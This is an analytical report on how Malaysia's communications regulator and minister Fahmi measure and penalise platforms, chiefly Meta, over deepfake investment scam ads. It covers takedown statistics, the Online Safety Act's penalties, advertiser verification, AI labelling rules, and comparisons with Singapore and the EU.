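None of the counts directly supports the charge that platforms are slow, because none includes the time between a request and a removal, or between a video's first appearance and the request. A platform that removed everything after a month would have a higher removal rate than one that removed 84 per cent within an hour, though the second would probably protect more people. Malaysia also had no deadline to measure platforms against in January 2025, when *Meta allowed scam ads using photos of Agong* (Wong, 2025) contrasted it with Indonesia, which required removal within four hours in urgent cases.

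In the podcast interview, Fahmi said platforms review the remaining 8 to 13 per cent of items and decide to leave them up. If so, the shortfall is mostly due to refusals, not slow responses. A platform that refuses to remove a real scam deserves criticism, but more for bad judgement than for delay.

The best sign of delay is in two of the deepfake counts, Teo's of October 2025 and Fahmi's of March 2026. Both start on 1 January 2022. Between their end dates, requests rose by 2,335 and removals by 2,601. If the counts used the same category and MCMC did not revise its records, platforms must have removed at least 266 items that MCMC had reported by 15 October and that were still up on that date. Some may have stayed online for months after MCMC's request, and others for only a day or two. This is weak evidence for the charge of delay, but it suggests that platforms removed some of the items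 outside the 77 per cent late, rather than refusing to remove them.

A removal rate also leaves out how many people saw a video. The British Quantum AI ads had up to 1.2 million views, yet every ad that Meta eventually removed would count as a success in a tally like MCMC's.

The counts also don't separate scam ads from ordinary posts. Fahmi told the upper house that most deepfakes appeared without accompanying text, which suggested to him that scammers were paying to distribute them, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Malaysia tightens grip on deepfakes with social media enforcement*. That is weak evidence, since anyone can post a video without a caption. MCMC could resolve this by recording whether each item it reports is an ad.

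Reposts can keep the removal rate high while a scam continues. When a scammer reposts a removed video and the platform removes it again, MCMC can record a second request and a second removal.

The count leaves out scams that nobody reports. Teo acknowledged this when she announced that scam removals had risen from 6,297 in 2023 to 63,652 in 2024. In The Star's *Ten-fold rise in number of scam-related content in 2024 compared to 2023* (2025), she said the figure was "only based on requests made by MCMC" and there might be more such content that officials did not know about. MCMC may also have started looking harder, so the tenfold rise does not mean that scams grew tenfold.

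### Facebook's share

Facebook accounted for 57 per cent of the nearly 160,000 items that platforms had removed by mid-2025, TikTok for 28 per cent and YouTube for 13 per cent, according to The Sun's *Social media platforms remove 159,518 harmful content*. Facebook also accounted for 59 per cent of MCMC's requests by September 2025 and 83 per cent of the deepfake scams in the August count.

Platform size may explain part of this. A service with more users and advertisers will carry more scams even if it polices them just as well, and neither Fahmi nor Teo has published requests per user or per ad. Where people look for scams may also affect the totals. MCMC acts on public complaints as well as its own monitoring, and Fahmi has said he searches Facebook every morning and sends in what he finds, which would raise Facebook's total.

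MCMC's own comparison in November 2025 was also uneven. The Vibes reported that MCMC compared 157,208 requests to Meta over ads for "unlawful online activities" with requests to other platforms over gambling ads alone. Meta would still have ranked first if only gambling requests were counted, since Facebook had received more than 120,000 of them by September, but the gap would have been smaller.

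Still, Facebook's size and the attention MCMC paid to it probably do not fully explain its lead in scam requests. The 203 requests over deepfake bullying in August 2025 split almost evenly, with 104 for Facebook and 98 for TikTok. If size or closer monitoring alone explained the lead, Facebook should have led the bullying count by a similar margin. Scammers seem to have preferred Facebook, perhaps because of its advertising tools or because its users had more money to invest. The numbers are small, and the preference may not have lasted, as TikTok had overtaken Facebook in scam requests by November 2026.

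### The losses he cites

Fahmi has also cited Malaysians' scam losses as evidence against Meta. The nearly RM330 million he cited for the first five months of 2023 covered scams of every kind on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. His comparison with 2022, which Wong reported, implies that losses were about RM264 million in all of that year and that the monthly average tripled in 2023.

By January 2025 Fahmi was citing RM432 million lost through Facebook alone and accusing Meta of having no response. Wong did not report the period this figure covered. It leaves out Instagram and WhatsApp and may cover a different length of time from the RM330 million, so comparing the two cannot show whether losses rose or fell.

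Neither figure measures losses to deepfakes. To calculate those losses, police would have to record whether a fake video first drew each victim in. They did not say whether one did so for the insurance agent who lost RM1.58 million.

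## How does Fahmi want platforms held liable, and what does Malaysian law provide?

Fahmi wants platforms to pay penalties to the state when they fail to control scams. He does not appear to have said publicly that they should repay the victims, and no section of the Online Safety Act requires them to.

Platforms can be held liable for failing to do any of four things: remove content on request, prevent scams from appearing, label AI content, and compensate people who lose money. Fahmi pressed for removal first, and by July 2023 the government was considering fines, SoyaCincau (2023) reported. In August 2025 he argued that the law should require labelling and that platforms should apply it consistently. On prevention, he pointed in September 2025 to the safety plans that the Act would require as proof of compliance, Bernama reported. By August 2026 he wanted platforms to find and block scams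 before anyone complained.

### From requests to licences

In 2022 MCMC could do little more than ask platforms to remove fake accounts and pages. Platforms removed 2,731 of them at its request between 2020 and November 2022, according to Wong (2022), in *MCMC*. MCMC said the pages were removed for breaking the platforms' own terms of service and community standards, so Meta was enforcing its own rules and not Malaysia's. Wong wanted Facebook fined each time it failed to remove a scam ad within 24 hours of a request. In May 2023, Wong reported, MCMC called for enforceable duties and suggested criminal sanctions for companies that "wilfully refuse" to stop crime on their services.

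The licensing rule took effect on 1 January 2025 and covers platforms with at least 8 million Malaysian users. A company that operates without a licence faces a fine of up to RM500,000, up to five years' imprisonment for those responsible, or both, plus RM1,000 for each day it continues after conviction. None of these penalties applies to running scam ads. The maximum fine is also small compared with Meta's Malaysian revenue, which *Malaysians are still getting screwed by Facebook Scam Ads* (Wong, 2025) put at RM2.5 billion in 2023, or RM500,000 in under two hours.

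Meta and Google were not on MCMC's list of licensees that April, and Wong had seen no serious action against them. According to Wong, the government had no plans in January to block unlicensed companies.

A foreign platform might have avoided the Online Safety Act's duties by never applying for a licence, because the Act applies to a foreign company only if it is licensed under the older communications law. The government closed this gap with a provision that automatically treats any social media or messaging provider with at least 8 million users as a licensee, as Malay Mail explained in January 2026.

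### What the Online Safety Act requires

The Act came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Media Selangor's *Govt to combat online scams via ONSA* (2026). The Government of Malaysia's *Online Safety Act 2025* (2025) lists nine kinds of harmful content and gives priority to two of them, child sexual abuse material and financial fraud. A deepfake that promotes a fake investment therefore falls under the Act as financial fraud, whether or not anyone can prove that AI made it.

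The Act has no separate rules for paid ads, but its duties apply to "content" on a service, which should include ads. It exempts private messaging features, so it covers a Facebook video that draws in a victim but probably not the WhatsApp chat that follows.

If a platform judges a video reported by a user to be fraud, it must immediately block access to the video while it checks further. Users can also complain to MCMC. If MCMC finds on reasonable grounds that the content is harmful, it must order the platform in writing to remove it permanently by a deadline. MCMC's decision overrides the platform's. The minister can also set removal deadlines by regulation, but Malaysia had none when the licensing rule began.

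| Breach | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating without a licence | RM500,000, five years' imprisonment or both; RM1,000 a day after conviction | Court |
| Defying an MCMC instruction to remove specific content | RM1 million; RM100,000 a day after conviction | Court |
| Defying an MCMC direction to comply with the Act | RM1 million; RM100,000 a day after conviction | Court |
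| Failing in a safety duty under Part III of the Act | RM10 million | MCMC |

Part III sets out duties about a platform's systems, which include following the measures in MCMC's codes, letting users report harmful content, having a mechanism for blocking fraud and preparing an online safety plan. The RM10 million penalty for failing in these duties is easier to impose than the smaller fines. MCMC can demand it by notice and recover it as a debt, although the platform can seek a review and then appeal to a tribunal. A RM1 million fine requires the Public Prosecutor's written consent and a conviction. Even so, Meta would earn RM10 million in about a day and a half at Wong's revenue figure, so the penalty would hurt the company only if MCMC imposed it repeatedly.

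The Act gives less support to Fahmi's demand that platforms act before anyone complains. Under the Act, a platform "may" remove suspected fraud on its own initiative but is not required to. There is no specific penalty for ignoring a user's report of a scam, and missing one deepfake is probably not a breach. To penalise a platform, MCMC would have to issue its own instruction or direction, or show that the platform had no proper system for blocking fraud.

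### The penalties reported in June 2026

*Platform gagal tangani judi dalam talian boleh didenda RM10 juta* (Zhahir, 2026) reported on 12 June that platforms could face penalties of up to RM10 million for failing to tackle online gambling content or ads. On 24 June, Fahmi told parliament that the RM1 million fine was for defying MCMC's written directives and the RM10 million penalty was for breaching Part III. A Tamil-language Malaysiakini report said the RM1 million fine was for failing to verify users' ages, but Fahmi's account matches the Act. Both penalties can also apply to scams.

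The gambling claim is harder to support. Gambling is not one of the nine kinds of harmful content, and *Short deadlines significant penalties Malaysia's Online Safety Act in focus* (2026), a July summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, still does not list it. MCMC could try to treat gambling ads as fraud or as "improper" content, but it has a much clearer case against investment scams.

Fahmi was less precise in February, when he said the fine for allowing deepfakes and scams was "between RM1 million and RM10 million". Both sums are maximums, and the Act sets no minimum. It punishes a platform for breaching a duty or defying an order, not merely because a deepfake appears on it.

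No penalty under the Act over scams had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The timetable partly explains this. MCMC published its two codes on 22 May, and they took effect on 1 June. Two days later, platforms were still waiting for regulations on the form and timing of their safety plans, according to Rahmat Lim's *MCMC issues Risk Mitigation Code and Child Protection Code* (2026). In August, Fahmi gave platforms more time to automate removals.

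MCMC may also have issued directions that the public does not know about. It must keep a register of them, but the Act gives only licensed companies the right to inspect it. MCMC can also help Fahmi make his case by ordering a company to hand over relevant information, which could include how long each removal took.

### Advertiser verification

The most promising rule against deepfake ads is in MCMC's Risk Mitigation Code. Platforms may accept ads only from advertisers they have checked against government records, such as a certificate of incorporation for a company or an identity document for a person, according to Skrine's *Online Safety Act 2025*. The day before the code took effect, The Vibes' *Identity verification required for social media advertisers under new online safety regime* (2026) called the checks a significant escalation in the campaign against online fraud. Google has also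 introduced a verification requirement for financial ads in Malaysia, Marketing-Interactive reported.

Wong had asked for such a rule in April 2025, pointing to Singapore, where Meta was already changing its checks to satisfy the government. He expected verification to drastically reduce scam ads from newly created pages. That seems plausible for scammers who keep replacing their pages, because each new page would need a new identity.

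Verification would do less against hijacked accounts, and scammers may also have companies they can use to pass it. The insurance agent in the 2025 police case sent her money to company bank accounts, and a company with a bank account can probably produce a certificate of incorporation. Verification would still give the police a name to start with.

### AI labels

In September 2025 Fahmi said platforms would have to mark AI content with labels such as "AI Generated" or "AI Enhanced". He accepted that AI could improve visuals but did not want people to use it for scams. His argument for consistency has some merit, because a missing label tells viewers very little if only some platforms label AI content.

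Labels have been mandatory since 1 June 2026, but the rule is narrower than Fahmi's description. According to Skrine, the code requires prominent labels on generated or manipulated images that closely resemble real people or places. Newswav's *MCMC rolls out codes to protect children online* reported that the duty applies "where appropriate". A platform may instead use another measure if it convinces MCMC that this will protect users better.

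Scammers will not label their own deepfakes, and the Act does not bind individual users, according to Rahmat Lim's *Online safety in Malaysia*. The duty therefore falls on the platform, which has to detect the fake first. Once it knows that a video shows a fake Anwar selling an investment, it should remove the video, which makes a label unnecessary.

If software detects that a video is AI-generated but misses the fraud, a warning label beside Anwar's face might still keep someone from losing money. But if viewers come to expect labels on AI content, a fake that escapes detection may look more genuine. Labelling is therefore a reasonable rule for AI content in general, but weak protection against investment scams.

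Fahmi also said that MCMC was studying whether to license applications that use AI. Licensing might cover the companies that make the tools, but scammers could still use software from abroad.

### Compensation

The idea that Meta should compensate victims was circulating in Malaysia by December 2022. Wong repeated a suggestion that, if Meta was so confident in its safeguards, it should fully repay people cheated by ads it had approved. There is no sign that Fahmi adopted the idea. The penalties he has proposed would go to the state, so a victim who wanted money from Meta would need another legal basis for a claim.

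The government has accepted a form of compensation in another sector. On 1 July 2026, Anwar said that e-wallet providers must fully compensate scam victims within seven working days if the provider had failed to implement the central bank's preventive measures, according to The Star's *Negligent e-wallet providers must compensate scam victims within seven working days* (2026).

A similar rule could make a platform pay when it runs a scam ad from an advertiser it never verified. Meta would then have a stronger reason to check advertisers than it has under a capped penalty, because the cost would grow with victims' losses. The main difficulty would be proving that the ad caused the loss, since the scammer does much of the persuading later and a bank sends the money. But platforms record who clicks on ads, so causation may be easier to prove for a paid ad than for an ordinary post.

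### Who decides what comes down

A regulator with the power to remove scams can also remove criticism of the government. Wong, who wanted tougher rules for Meta, acknowledged in 2022 that people could see them as restricting free speech. When Fahmi denied in September 2026 that MCMC was a political tool, Akmal did not name the accusers.

One concern is that the Act's definition of harmful content includes material that may promote "ill-will or hostility" among the public or disturb public tranquillity, which a government could apply to harsh political criticism. Another is that the communications minister appoints the members of the appeal tribunal and can suspend them for misbehaviour or incapacity. However, a High Court judge must chair the tribunal, people can seek judicial review, and platforms' safety measures must not unreasonably limit expression. The concern about political criticism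 is also much weaker for investment scams, because a false promise of a 100-fold return is hard to mistake for political speech.

Fahmi answered that MCMC serves the public, who complain to it about bullying, intimate images and scams, and that Facebook or TikTok ultimately decides what to remove. He had made a similar point in June 2025, saying the government could not tell platforms to remove content unless it broke the law, according to The Sun's *Only platform providers can block social media content says Fahmi*.

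That answer is true only of voluntary takedown requests, because a platform that defies a written instruction under the Act risks a fine. Most requests are probably still voluntary. MCMC had made 470,593 requests by mid-August 2026, and at the removal rate Fahmi estimated, platforms did not comply with roughly 38,000 to 61,000 of them. If all the requests had been binding, each of those cases could have been a criminal offence, yet no prosecution is known.

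Fahmi's main defence against the charge of political misuse is that platforms can refuse requests, but their refusals also produce the shortfall he complains about. He could resolve this by insisting on near-total compliance for fraud while leaving platforms more room to refuse requests about political posts. To make that distinction credible, MCMC would need to publish how many binding instructions it issues and for which kinds of content.

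### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore has made more specific demands of Meta. On 24 September 2025, its police gave the company six days to comply with an order to act against Facebook ads and accounts that impersonated senior officials. The order required enhanced facial recognition and faster review of reports from users in Singapore, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). Police had disrupted about 2,000 such ads and accounts in roughly a year. A later directive extended protection to other people at high risk of impersonation and required Meta to finish introducing facial recognition for notable users by 30 June 2026, the ministry said.

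The maximum fine for defying either directive is S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day after conviction. Malaysia's Act sets the same amounts in ringgit, which is worth about a third as much. MCMC could probably issue a similar direction based on Meta's duty to block fraud, and protecting Anwar's likeness would be an obvious first step.

Singapore has since gone further. Under its newer code, social media platforms must block suspected scam ads before publication, Singapore Law Watch reported. A bill introduced in August 2026 would raise the maximum penalty for each breach of anti-scam duties to S$10 million, according to AsiaOne's *New anti-scam Bill empowers authorities to fine online service providers* (2026).

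The European Commission has examined Meta's systems as a whole, and on 3 December 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads, including those that use altered media to fake celebrity endorsements. It wants Meta to verify advertisers, make scam ads easier to report and share intelligence with banks, according to The News International's *Meta faces EU fines over Facebook and Instagram scam concerns* (2026). Meta has not yet had to pay anything.

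The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach this stage. MCMC is not unusually slow by comparison, since its code has been in force for only six months. But the Commission has publicly set out what it thinks Meta did wrong, while MCMC has published no comparable finding from the investigation it announced in November 2025.
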